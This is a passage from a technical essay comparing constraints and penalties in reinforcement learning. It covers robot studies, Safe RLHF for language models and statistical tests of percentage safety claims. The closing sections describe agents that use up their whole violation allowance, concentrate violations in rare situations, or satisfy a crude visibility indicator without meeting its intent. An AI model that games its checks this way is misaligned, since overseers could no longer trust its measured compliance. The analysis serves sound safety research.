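### What this means for the reward hypothesis

Szepesvári distinguishes two readings of the reward hypothesis. It can be strategic advice that researchers will make faster progress by concentrating on problems with a single objective, or a literal claim that one reward function is enough for any problem. Constrained problems challenge the literal claim. He reports that a CMDP cannot in general be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and actions.

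The lava example shows why. No reward can make the 25% mixture better than both the shortcut and the detour, even if the reward depends on everything that happens within an episode, because the expected reward of a mixture always lies between the expected rewards of its parts. But a designer with a 1% limit ranks the mixture above both, because the shortcut alone breaks the limit and the detour alone earns less. The best behaviour for a single reward can produce the right percentage only if the agent has some memory that lasts from one episode to the next, like the multiplier in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method.

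*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to the wider class of goals that can be expressed as a convex function of the visitation distribution, including constrained problems and imitating an expert. It shows that no stationary reward, one that stays the same over time, can represent this class in general. A penalty that changes with the multiplier is not stationary, so the result does not apply to it.

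*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines which tasks can be expressed by a reward that depends only on the present state and action. A designer specifies each task as a set of acceptable policies, or as a ranking of policies or of whole episodes. The paper proves that some of these tasks have no suitable reward, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes one of the counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. They always earn the same reward, so no reward function can rank one above the other.

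Using several reward signals removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of reward signals. This supports specifying each requirement separately, but the result does not cover the randomised policies that percentage requirements may need. The paper also gives no algorithm for checking its conditions.

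*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the remaining disagreement in terms of values. If the hypothesis is true, a reward function can represent only goals that are all comparable and commensurable, meaning that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another. A strict limit on lava rules this out, because no number of goals reached would justify exceeding 1%. A designer who would accept 1.1% for a large enough gain has a commensurable goal, and a single reward could represent that trade-off if the designer knew the exchange rate.

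## Comparisons of constraints and penalties on robots and language models

In theory, a well-chosen penalty can often do as well as a constraint, so the comparison depends largely on how hard such a penalty is to find. Several recent robot studies train with constraints and compare the results with those from penalties or hand-written rewards. The studies differ in how much effort went into the penalties, and few set a limit that a designer would recognise as a percentage.

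### A safe gradient method on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues use neither a penalty weight nor a Lagrange multiplier. At each update, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, proposes a change that should raise the reward. Their method then tests the direction $\xi$ of that change against

$$\alpha V + \nabla V^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2} \lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

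Here $V$ is the expected total cost minus its limit, so it is positive when the policy breaks the limit. The second term is the predicted rate of change of $V$ in the direction $\xi$, and the third makes the test stricter for large changes. The designer chooses the positive settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the direction passes, training applies PPO's change unchanged. If it fails, the method uses the nearest direction that passes, which can be calculated exactly. If no direction passes, the update aims only to reduce the cost.

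A policy below the limit may therefore move towards it, but an update with step size $h$ can close at most about a fraction $\alpha h$ of the gap. A policy over the limit must reduce its excess by at least that fraction. The test uses current estimates and does not add up past violations, so it avoids one cause of the overshoot seen with multipliers.

Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay below a bound that depends on estimation errors, and that an unsafe initial policy approaches this bound. Their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of sampled episodes and the step size. Even if they had, the guarantee would be weak for squatting. With the published settings, $\alpha h$ is 0.00001, so the guaranteed reduction of an initial violation is only about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of training, and the robot learned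 to comply far faster than that.

In these experiments, up to 10% of the humanoid's episodes and 5% of the drone's may contain a violation. Mestres and colleagues convert these limits into a cost per step. A humanoid episode has 500 steps, so an unsafe step has a cost of 0.9998 and a safe step gives a credit of up to 0.0002. They also smooth the cost, so that the credit shrinks to zero as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. A robot that spends all its time at the edge therefore builds up no credit, and a single violation would put it over the limit.

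Smoothing makes the limit stricter than 10%, but at these settings discounting loosens it so much that the limit no longer guarantees any maximum share of affected episodes. The program also estimates costs from segments of 24 to 32 steps, about half a second of humanoid motion, and ignores any violation that an action causes after the segment ends. The 10% is therefore part of the cost function, but training does not check whether the final share of affected episodes is 10%.

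They tested the method on four tasks, using a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone:

| Task | Safety limit | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Squatting | Base of the body at least 0.4 m high | PPO without a penalty, PPO with several penalty weights, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, Constrained Policy Optimization |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | PPO without a penalty |
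| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited roll and pitch, centre of pressure within the area spanned by the feet | PPO without a penalty |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | PPO with safety penalties |

In all three humanoid tasks, the constrained robot broke the limits far less often than one trained by PPO on the same task reward. The comparison is a weak test, because only the motion the robot had to imitate discouraged the forbidden heights in the squatting and crawling rewards. In walking, the constrained robot also eventually earned a reward comparable to the PPO robot's.

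Squatting is the fairest test. The safe gradient method did better on both safety and reward than Constrained Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that restricts each update to small changes within the cost limit. It was also safer than the multiplier method, with very similar reward. But PPO with a suitable penalty weight matched the safe gradient method on both measures. Mestres and colleagues respond that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that a designer has no clear way to choose it in advance. This is plausible and fits the arithmetic of break-even weights in the arena, but they varied the weight only in the squatting task, so their experiments do not measure how much the right weight changes between tasks.

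The multiplier method may also have been at a disadvantage, because it used OpenAI's public implementation with one initial value and one learning rate, and the paper reports no search over either. The squatting result is best read as a tie between the new method and a tuned penalty, with the ordinary multiplier method less thoroughly tested.

The drone had to hover at a target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted about and others flew towards it. The PPO baseline received penalties for entering the safety margin, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for collisions, but it still gave up safety for a higher return. The safe gradient method kept violations low throughout training and achieved a comparable return. When Mestres and colleagues increased the penalties, PPO's training became unstable. They concede that more careful tuning might have made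 the penalised drone safer.

They also say that their own settings needed little tuning on the drone. But $\alpha$ is 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid, which is 5,000 times smaller, so a designer could not simply reuse one robot's settings on the other. The constraint replaces the search for one weight but leaves the other weights in the reward. The walking task still combines 19 hand-weighted terms, for things such as stride length, foot slip and arm posture.

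Policies trained this way ran on the physical humanoid and drone without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. The simulated comparisons used five seeds per method. The paper presents their violation rates only as curves, so readers can see which method was safer but not whether a robot's final violation rate was 2% or 8% of episodes.

### Building a task from constraints alone

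In the arena, Roy and colleagues' agent solved the task under all five limits only when they also made success a constraint. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and removed the main reward altogether. Training then maximises

$$\sum_{m} \lambda_m\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t g_m(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where each $g_m$ is positive when the agent does better than constraint $m$ demands and negative when it does worse. The expression looks like an ordinary weighted reward, except that the weights $\lambda_m$ are multipliers that training adjusts.

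They offer the designer four kinds of constraint. Each limits either a probability or an average value, at one chosen time step or over the whole episode. Their derivation shows that an "episode probability" constraint of 1% limits the discounted share of steps, not the share of episodes as its name suggests.

A probability limit at a single time step is easier to interpret because each episode contains that step once, so the limit applies to a share of episodes. The discount factor multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels. A requirement such as "the agent has reached the goal by the last step in 99% of episodes" fits this form exactly if every episode has a well-defined last step.

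Ishihara and colleagues tried the approach on Tachyon 3, a Sony robot with six telescopic legs and wheels, which had to stand up from random starting poses. Twelve constraints required the hip angles to end within 0.001 radians of their targets and the knee positions within 0.001 metres. Others required zero probability of falling, of the body touching the floor and of swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. A last constraint required a level body. None used a percentage between 0 and 100, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether training can hit a target such as 99%.

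For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues wrote five reward functions by hand. Each combined some measure of the robot's distance from the upright pose with a penalty of 1 for falling. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the constrained robot only the pose and falling constraints. Only the constrained robot reached the upright pose. They add that they "do not claim that there is no reward function that can achieve this task".

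The caution is necessary because the comparison changes several things at once. The hand-written rewards combine the angles, positions and velocities of all six legs into one number. The constrained version leaves out the velocities, scores each joint separately and gives each its own adjustable weight. Only one of the five rewards has an explicit weight on the pose, and the paper lists a single value for it. A fixed-weight reward using the same constraint functions, perhaps with the final multipliers as weights, would have isolated the benefit of adjusting the weights.

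The further constraints worked unevenly, as these averages over ten runs show:

| Constraints in force | Pose score (1 is perfect) | Body touching the floor | Fastest joint, radians per second | Final roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9° |
| Also floor contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9° |
| Also leg speed | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 | 3.8° |
| Also a level body | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06° |

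Adding the contact constraint cut floor contact from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the robot's top leg speed nearly tripled. With all five kinds of constraint in force, the robot touched the floor slightly more than it had with no contact constraint, even though the limit was zero. The differences are small and there were only ten runs, so chance may explain them. Still, automatically adjusting the weights did not prevent the constraints from competing. The multipliers for pose, contact and leg speed rose gradually during training, which Ishihara and colleagues take as a sign that these constraints were hard to meet.

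The learning algorithm also mattered. Their own algorithm, which estimates the distribution of future values instead of only the average, learned fastest. A version of soft actor-critic with multipliers reached similar final performance, but a multiplier version of PPO failed to learn the task. The two successful algorithms reuse stored experience, as Roy and colleagues' method does. On an inverted pendulum, the PPO version failed again when the constraint applied only to the final step.

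The finished controller stood the physical robot up from all 19 poses tested. Standing up suits this approach because the designer can say when the robot has succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues note that a task such as walking as fast as possible still needs a reward, since it has no natural threshold. Most percentage requirements come with a task of this kind, in which reaching the goal sooner is always better.

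### Weights that follow the robot's tilt

A multiplier reacts to violations after they have happened. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong instead adjust the weights as a walking robot approaches a limit. Let $\tilde{R}_i$ be a cautious estimate of how far the robot tilts in direction $i$, and $\tau_i$ the permitted tilt. Their method, ROGER, computes

$$\Delta = \min\left(1,\; \sum_i \left(\tilde{R}_i/\tau_i\right)^2\right),$$

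gives the main reward a weight of $1-\Delta$, and divides the remaining weight $\Delta$ among the penalties according to how close each tilt is to its limit. If the robot is level from side to side and pitches forward to half its limit, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and the reward keeps a weight of 0.75. At the full limit, the reward's weight is zero and training concentrates on reducing the tilt. The weights can change within a single stride.

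The limits here are on the angles themselves, 0.2 radians (about 11°) for roll and for pitch, rather than on how often the robot may exceed them. The rule would also be a poor fit for a percentage that the agent should use up. If the designer allows 1% of time in lava and the agent is at 0.5%, the rule has already moved a quarter of the weight to the penalty, although the agent is within its allowance. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong assume that the best behaviour incurs no penalty, which makes sense for a walking robot's tilt but not for a useful short cut through lava.

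The ROGER paper gives the alternative methods a fairer test than most comparisons do, because it chooses every method's settings by grid search and repeats each condition more than ten times. On a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped, the fixed penalty led to three violations in 25,000 training steps (0.012%) and ROGER to one in 50,000 (0.002%), but with so few events the difference could be chance. The paper also fits a smooth curve to the recorded angles and estimates a violation probability of about two in a trillion for the fixed penalty. The three observed violations show that this estimate is far too low, so the counts are better evidence.

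The methods differed more clearly in speed. The robot trained with ROGER reached 0.6 metres per second, as fast as one trained for speed alone, while the robot trained with the fixed penalty reached about 0.3. This is a doubling, though the paper describes it as a 50% gain. The result depends on the weight chosen from the grid search. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong selected settings that combined high reward with few violations, and a lighter penalty might have produced a faster robot that tilted too far somewhat more often. A plot of speed against violations for the whole grid would show how fast the robot was under each method at the same violation rate.

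The ordinary multiplier method did worse than the fixed penalty, with tilts of about 20° and an estimated violation probability of 2%. One likely reason is that the multiplier needs several updates to rise to a useful level, and the robot can tilt too far in the meantime. This delay matters when a physical robot learns by walking, since every fall may damage it, but much less for a simulated game character.

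CRPO, an algorithm that ignores the reward and reduces the violation whenever it exceeds a set tolerance, had no violations in 25,000 steps. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also cite a comparison by Lee and colleagues in which a quadruped trained with the same algorithm had about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the robots, constraints and learning methods differed, but they show that a violation rate from one experiment is a poor guide to the rate in another.

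In a second test, a simulated one-legged hopper travelled 20% further with ROGER than with a standard benchmark's default reward, and used 57% less torque. The penalty baseline was weak because nobody had designed its default weights to keep torque and tilt within these limits. On the physical quadruped, all five training trials finished without a fall. Each took almost an hour, and the robot reached 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes.

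### Ending the reward when a robot breaks a limit

Earlier work on legged robots also tried to make limits easier to state. Lee and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used explicit constraints in physical units, with separate critics for the costs. *Constraints as Terminations* (Chane-Sane and colleagues, 2024) avoided the extra critics by giving violations a probability of ending future rewards.

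Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, applied the idea to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The robot had to walk across lunar terrain and place the end of its arm at a target position and angle. If $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, the chance of losing all further reward at a given step is

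$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0, c_i)}{c_i^{\max}}\right).$$

Here $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest violation seen in training, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability for that limit. Hard limits, such as not falling, have a maximum of 100%. For soft limits, the maximum rose gradually from 5% to 25% during training. The simulation itself continues, and the program multiplies the current and later rewards by $1-\delta$.

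If the robot exceeds its speed limit by a quarter of the largest excess seen so far, $\delta$ is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. After ten such steps, which take a fifth of a second, the robot's expected reward has fallen to about 52% of what it would otherwise have been. Only the worst violation at each step counts, so a milder violation of a second limit doesn't reduce the expected reward further.

The method's derivation begins with a percentage requirement, that the probability of violating each limit stay below a threshold. The threshold then disappears. It does not occur in the formula for $\delta$, and the designer sets $p_i^{\max}$ instead. A maximum termination probability of 25% does not mean that the robot will break the limit 25% of the time, or any other predictable share. The results make this plain, because every soft limit had the same 25% maximum:

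| Soft limit | Time in violation, all limits | Time in violation, hard limits only |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints close to their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Feet not slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Feet not stumbling | 0% | 3.42% |

The figures come from 5,000 simulated episodes on easy ground, in which the robot with all limits never broke a hard limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues attribute the high figure for speed to a conflict in the task. The most distant targets were 2.5 metres away, and at the speed limit of 0.25 metres per second the robot needed the whole ten-second episode to cover that distance, so it exceeded the limit in order to arrive. A designer who needed at most 1% would have to adjust $p_i^{\max}$ by trial and error, much like a penalty weight. On steep hills, the robot's time above the speed limit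 rose to 15.14% with the same settings.

This kind of termination can also weaken penalties. Designers often subtract a penalty for a quantity such as motor power, and the factor $1-\delta$ shrinks that penalty along with the reward. Suppose a step earns a task reward of 1 and a power penalty of 0.4. With $\delta = 0.25$, the net reward falls from 0.6 to 0.45. If the penalty had kept its full size, the net reward would have fallen to 0.35. Breaking the limit therefore lowers the net reward by less than the designer intended, and power use often rises in the same movements that break limits.

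If the penalty is larger than the task reward, the agent has an incentive to break the limit. With a penalty of 1.2, the net reward is −0.2, and breaking the limit raises it to −0.15. An agent that expects more such steps gains even more, because termination also removes their negative rewards. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues make the broader claim that the combination encourages violations. However, if an agent's future net reward is positive, termination still lowers its total reward, so the incentive to obey the limit is weaker than intended but the agent does not necessarily gain by breaking it.

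They fix this by replacing each penalty with a bounded bonus, for example a bonus that is largest when power use is zero and shrinks towards zero as power use rises. A violation can then only reduce the total. This works in their task because every episode lasts ten seconds. In the arena, a bonus at every step would make the agent stall beside the goal again.

The argument is mathematical, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a version with penalties to measure the effect. They also did not compare their robot with one trained on tuned penalties for the limits themselves. The other robots they trained had some of the limits removed. Removing the joint-position limit, for instance, raised the share of time the robot violated it from 6.45% to 52.91%. This shows that the limits shaped the robot's movement, but a penalty might have done so too.

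### Limits on a language model's answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, usually to produce answers that people prefer. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which applies the constrained formulation to this training. It learns two scores from human judgements: a reward for helpful answers and a cost for harmful ones. Training maximises the average reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit.

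A limit on the average score does not limit the rate of harmful answers. Suppose a cost score above zero marks an answer as harmful and the average must not exceed zero. If nine answers score −1 and one scores +5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets the limit although 10% of its answers are harmful. It could give more harmful answers and still meet the limit if the harmless ones scored lower.

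An indicator cost for answers that a classifier judges harmful, with a limit of, say, 0.01, would close this gap. If each answer is a complete episode with one cost at the end, only the share of episodes matters, not the share of steps. However, an indicator would give training less guidance because it treats a barely harmful answer the same as a dangerous one.

The designer would also have to say which questions the 1% refers to. If 5% of questions invite harmful answers and all the harmful answers come from these, an overall rate of 1% means the model answers one in five of those questions harmfully.

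### How strong the penalty baselines were

In the robot studies, adding a safety limit made robots break it less often than training on the task reward alone. A penalty would probably do that too, so the comparisons that matter are the only two in which the penalty had been tuned. On squatting, the tuned penalty did as well as the constrained method. On the walking quadruped, it was safer than an ordinary multiplier and about as safe as the adaptive weights, but half as fast as the latter.

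These results better support the claim that constraints save tuning than the claim that they achieve behaviour penalties cannot. Even the saving is uncertain, because none of the studies reports how many training runs each method took, including those used to choose settings such as $\alpha$ or $p_i^{\max}$. None sets a target such as 1% of steps and reports how close the trained robot came to it, which is the result a designer with a percentage requirement would most want to see.

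## Checking a 99% claim and what it leaves out

Rates measured during training come from a policy that keeps changing, so the designer has to freeze the finished agent and run it on fresh episodes to find out whether it meets its percentage. The test must also run the policy exactly as the game will for players. If the game switches off the policy's randomness, the test should do the same.

### Testing a share of episodes

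Suppose at least 99% of episodes must be free of lava, and the agent completes $n$ independent test episodes without touching any. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An agent whose violation rate exceeds the bound would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. For a bound of 1%, the exact formula gives 298.1, so the designer needs 299 clean episodes.

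If the agent touches lava in $k$ of the episodes, the bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of $k$ or fewer violations is 5%. A claim of "99% of episodes" then needs a longer test:

| Violations seen | Episodes needed | Observed violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance. Someone who plans 299 episodes, sees one violation and carries on to 473 gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true violation rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

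Each check in the training curves of Roy and colleagues uses ten episodes. Ten successes in a row support only the claim that the agent fails in less than 26% of episodes, while the arena's goal requirement allows 1%. Pooling the five seeds gives 50 episodes and a bound of 5.8%, but that bound applies to the average of five different agents. Pooling the last 30 checks of one run would give 300 episodes, but from 30 versions of the policy. The agents in the penalty search were tested much better, on 1,000 episodes each, where up to four failures would still support a 99% success rate.

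Choosing the saved version of a policy that does best over ten episodes introduces a further error. An agent that fails in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so among many saved versions some will look perfect by luck. The designer can still choose a version this way, but then needs to test it on new episodes.

### Testing a share of steps

Most of the arena's requirements limit the share of steps, and a test of 50 episodes with 200 steps each provides 10,000 steps. Steps within an episode are correlated, because an agent that is in a pond at one step is probably still there at the next, and the layout of lava and goal stays the same for the whole episode. The episodes are independent of each other, so the designer should calculate one total per episode and base the interval on those totals.

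Let $y_i$ be the number of lava steps in episode $i$, $\bar{y}$ the average of these totals and $s$ their standard deviation. The 95% upper bound on the average total is

$$\bar{y} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.68 for 50 episodes. Dividing by the episode length turns the bound into a share of steps.

Suppose the agent spends 20 steps in lava in three of the 50 episodes and avoids it in the rest. Its measured share is 60 out of 10,000 steps, or 0.6%. Treating the steps as independent gives an upper bound of 0.73%, so the agent seems to comply. Treating each episode's total as one observation gives an average of 1.2 steps, a standard deviation of 4.8 and an upper bound of 2.34 steps, or 1.17%, so the test does not show that the agent meets a 1% limit.

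When episodes differ in length, the designer can replace $y_i$ with $y_i - 0.01 L_i$, where $L_i$ is the length of episode $i$, and check that the upper bound on the average is below zero. This tests the share of violations among all steps pooled across episodes, so long episodes with few violations can still offset short episodes with many.

The formula fails when violations are very rare. If all 50 episodes are clean, the standard deviation is zero and the bound is 0%, which 50 episodes cannot establish. The designer can then use the episode test instead, which shows that at most 5.8% of episodes touch lava. If all episodes have the same length, the share of steps in lava cannot be higher than that. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any distribution of totals, but it needs about 60,000 episodes to reduce its margin to half a percentage point.

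### Training to a stricter limit

An agent that only just complies will usually fail the test. With a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.035%, or one violation in 2,800 episodes. In a longer test, the agent's true rate can be closer to the permitted rate. Over 2,000 episodes, the designer can accept up to 12 violations, and an agent with a true rate of 0.5% passes 79% of the time.

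The designer therefore has to train to a stricter limit than the one the agent must meet. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, calculate such a margin for language models. They start from Safe RLHF's limit $\tau$ on the average cost of an answer and tighten the constraint to

$$\text{mean cost} + \left( 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}} \right) \times \text{standard deviation of the cost} \le \tau.$$

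Here $B$ is the number of answers in each training batch, $n$ is the number they reserve for a final test, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are the matching values from the t-distribution. They found by experiment that the factors 4 and 2 balance safety and helpfulness well. A larger margin than the test requires is sensible because training evaluates the cost many times on the same data, so a model may look safe there partly by chance.

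In the lava example, the standard deviation of 4.8 steps is 2.4% of an episode. The second term alone would give a margin of about 0.25 percentage points for a test of 1,000 episodes and 0.8 for a test of 100. Instead of 1%, the designer would then train to a limit of 0.75% with the longer test or 0.2% with the shorter one.

### Methods that return a policy only if it passes

Chittepu and colleagues build the final test into the algorithm. It splits the data into two parts, trains a candidate model on the first and uses the second to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can keep the old model or collect more data.

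Algorithms with this kind of guarantee are called Seldonian. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) applied the idea to diabetes treatment, where an algorithm adjusted the settings that determine a patient's insulin doses. The algorithm could replace the doctor's initial range of settings only if the data showed, with 95% confidence, that the change would not make low blood sugar more common. With about 180 days of data, it almost always found a change that met this requirement. Because the requirement compared the new settings with the doctor's initial range, nobody had to choose an acceptable percentage of low readings.

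The guarantee limits the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, and it counts "No Solution Found" as safe. It does not mean that 95% of the returned policies are safe. If training always produced agents slightly over the limit, the test would reject about 95% of them, and every agent that passed would be unsafe.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee too. If a designer retrains after each failure and tests again at the 5% level, at least one of 14 borderline agents will more likely than not pass. To correct for this, the designer can divide the 5% among a planned number of attempts. With five attempts at 1% each, every test needs 459 clean episodes instead of 299.

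Chittepu and colleagues ran their method 30 times with a permitted failure rate of 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. By the formula used for clean episodes, 30 successes support a failure rate below 9.5%, so 30 runs are just enough to support the 10% limit. However, the runs used resampled versions of one data set and were not fully independent. All 30 candidates also passed the final test, so the experiment shows that the stricter training limit works but doesn't show whether the test catches unsafe models. The proof assumes that the test samples are independent, that their average follows a normal distribution and that users' questions stay the same after release.

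#### Verified policies for simulated robots

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) presents a method that returns a robot controller only if sampling supports, with 99% confidence, the claim that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A scenario is the starting state and random disturbances of one episode. The controller fails if it breaks a safety limit at any step or earns less than a stated minimum reward. When sampling finds failures, the method adds those scenarios to the training set and continues.

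Each successful test covers well over 1,000 scenarios without a failure. A single test at these levels needs only 459, but the longer run allows for repeated attempts. A controller that fails in 1% of scenarios would pass 1,000 in a row with a probability of about 0.00004, so its chance of doing so at least once in 200 attempts would still be below 1%.

Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 publicly available controllers that other developers had trained with standard algorithms, and 19 failed. A single failure is enough to fail the test, so some of those 19 may still succeed in at least 99% of scenarios. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail a test of 1,000 scenarios 63% of the time.

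Their own humanoid controller passed with a guaranteed minimum reward of 12,240, which is higher than the best average they cite from other methods, 11,888. They write that it never falls, whatever its starting state, but the certificate supports only a failure rate of at most 1%. Training took nearly 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one. The standard methods took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics card. All the tests ran in simulation.

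#### Probably approximately safe guarantees

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, also try to identify the situations in which an agent is safe. They run a trained agent, label each episode as safe or unsafe, and fit two boundaries, one strict and one lenient, around the states from which it seems to behave safely. They then train the agent further on episodes that lead to states between the two, where its safety is uncertain.

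The sample-size condition generalises the episode test. For a boundary with one adjustable parameter and no violations, it reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \delta$, the calculation that gave 299 episodes. Here $\epsilon$ is the bound on the violation rate, $N$ is the number of episodes and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. Each additional parameter requires more data, because a more flexible boundary can fit the sampled episodes by chance.

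With 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.001$, the extra training narrowed the estimated range of violation rates from 11–41% to 9–18% for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for a cart balancing a pole. Ordinary further training left the upper bounds at 45% and 43%. The method improved the guarantees considerably, but an upper bound of 15% is still far from 1%. If all 1,000 episodes had been free of violations, they would have supported an upper bound of 0.7% at the same confidence.

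Prashant and Easwaran assume that the agent is safe in every initial state and that the sampled episodes are representative of those after release. They call the second assumption trivial, but this is questionable because their introduction lists a difference between training and deployment as one of the obstacles to safety.

Other methods account for confidence during training. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lets the designer specify a probability and a confidence level, and adjusts the reward according to the estimated confidence that the policy meets the requirement. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions and with high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode.

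### Agents that use the whole allowance

Even when a test supports the percentage, the agent may behave in ways the designer did not intend. A designer may choose a 1% limit to allow for occasional accidents, but an agent that gains from crossing lava will cross it as often as the limit allows.

Benchmark results are consistent with this. Curcio and colleagues list published results for eight constrained algorithms on six tasks that reward robots for speed but also limit it. Only two of the 48 results had no violations on average. The paper does not give the limit on violations used in training, so the figures cannot show whether the robots reached it.

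The designer can lower the limit, or keep it and add a small fixed penalty for lava to the reward. In the earlier example, where a short cut through lava broke even at a penalty of 0.053 per step, a penalty of 0.06 would make the agent walk round the lava. It would still cross lava for larger gains, up to the limit. The designer has to choose the penalty, but the choice matters less than it would without a constraint, because the constraint still holds the agent to 1% if the penalty is too low.

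### Violations concentrated in certain situations

Violations can concentrate in a few arenas, just as harmful answers can concentrate in a few questions. In a constructed example, one arena out of 20 has a wide lava field in front of the goal. The agent spends 20% of its steps in lava there and none elsewhere. If all episodes have the same length, it spends 1% of its total steps in lava. A chance constraint requiring 99% of episodes to be free of lava contact would reject this agent. But if only 1% of arenas had such a lava field, the agent would satisfy the constraint while touching lava in every one of them.

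The most direct remedy is a separate limit for each type of situation. The difficult arenas account for 5% of all steps, so to allow lava in 1% of those steps, the designer would limit it to 0.05% of all steps. That is one step in a batch of 2,000, so training would need much larger batches or more episodes from difficult arenas.

With five requirements and four types of arena, the designer has to choose 20 thresholds, each with its own multiplier, and the arena agent already struggled with five. To support "99% of episodes" in all four types with 95% confidence overall, the designer also needs 437 episodes of each type without a violation. A simulator can generate these on demand, but if the arenas are random, collecting 437 episodes of a type that occurs 5% of the time would take nearly 9,000 episodes.

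Separate limits also require the designer to know which situations are difficult. Curcio and colleagues' method avoids this by collecting the scenarios where the controller failed and concentrating training on the worst of them. The designer does not have to define categories, but the method needs far more computing time.

### Brief touches and deep wades

An indicator cost is 1 at every step the character touches lava, however deep it sinks, so it can favour the worse violation. In another constructed example, a character can cross a lava pond in two steps through the deep centre or in four along the shallow edge. The deep route uses half as much of the allowance, so an agent near its limit will prefer it.

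Adding a second indicator for deep lava, with a limit of perhaps 0.1%, keeps the meaning of both percentages simple. The designer has to choose one more threshold and decide what depth counts as deep.

The alternative is a graded cost, which gives the agent a reason to stay in shallow lava. If a step in shallow lava costs 0.2 and a step in deep lava costs 1, the edge route costs 0.8 and the centre route 2. However, a limit of 0.01 then allows 1% of steps in deep lava, 5% in shallow lava or any mixture in between, and the designer has to justify the 0.2. Chittepu and colleagues used a graded score for harmful answers and tried five limits from 0 down to −12, but nobody could tell from a limit of −12 how many answers would be harmful. In a single run for each limit, their method met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

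If the concern is long visits rather than deep ones, a two-number chance constraint on the lava steps per episode is more suitable.

### Indicators that miss the intended behaviour

The program can only count what its indicator detects. Roy and colleagues count the marker as visible when it lies within a cone of fixed angle in front of the character. As they describe it, this test does not check whether anything blocks the view. OpenWorld has buildings and mountains, so a character could meet the 90% requirement while facing a wall with the marker behind it, though they do not report this happening.

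A better indicator could trace a line from the character's eyes to the marker, though the designer would then have to decide how much of the marker must be visible and from how far away. Testing the agent with a different measure from the one used in training also helps, since an agent that has learned to exploit one indicator may not satisfy another. Chittepu and colleagues did something similar by asking GPT-4 to compare answers on 100 new prompts. It judged their model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This supports the direction of the improvement in their own cost score, but comparing two models does not show how often either gives a harmful answer.

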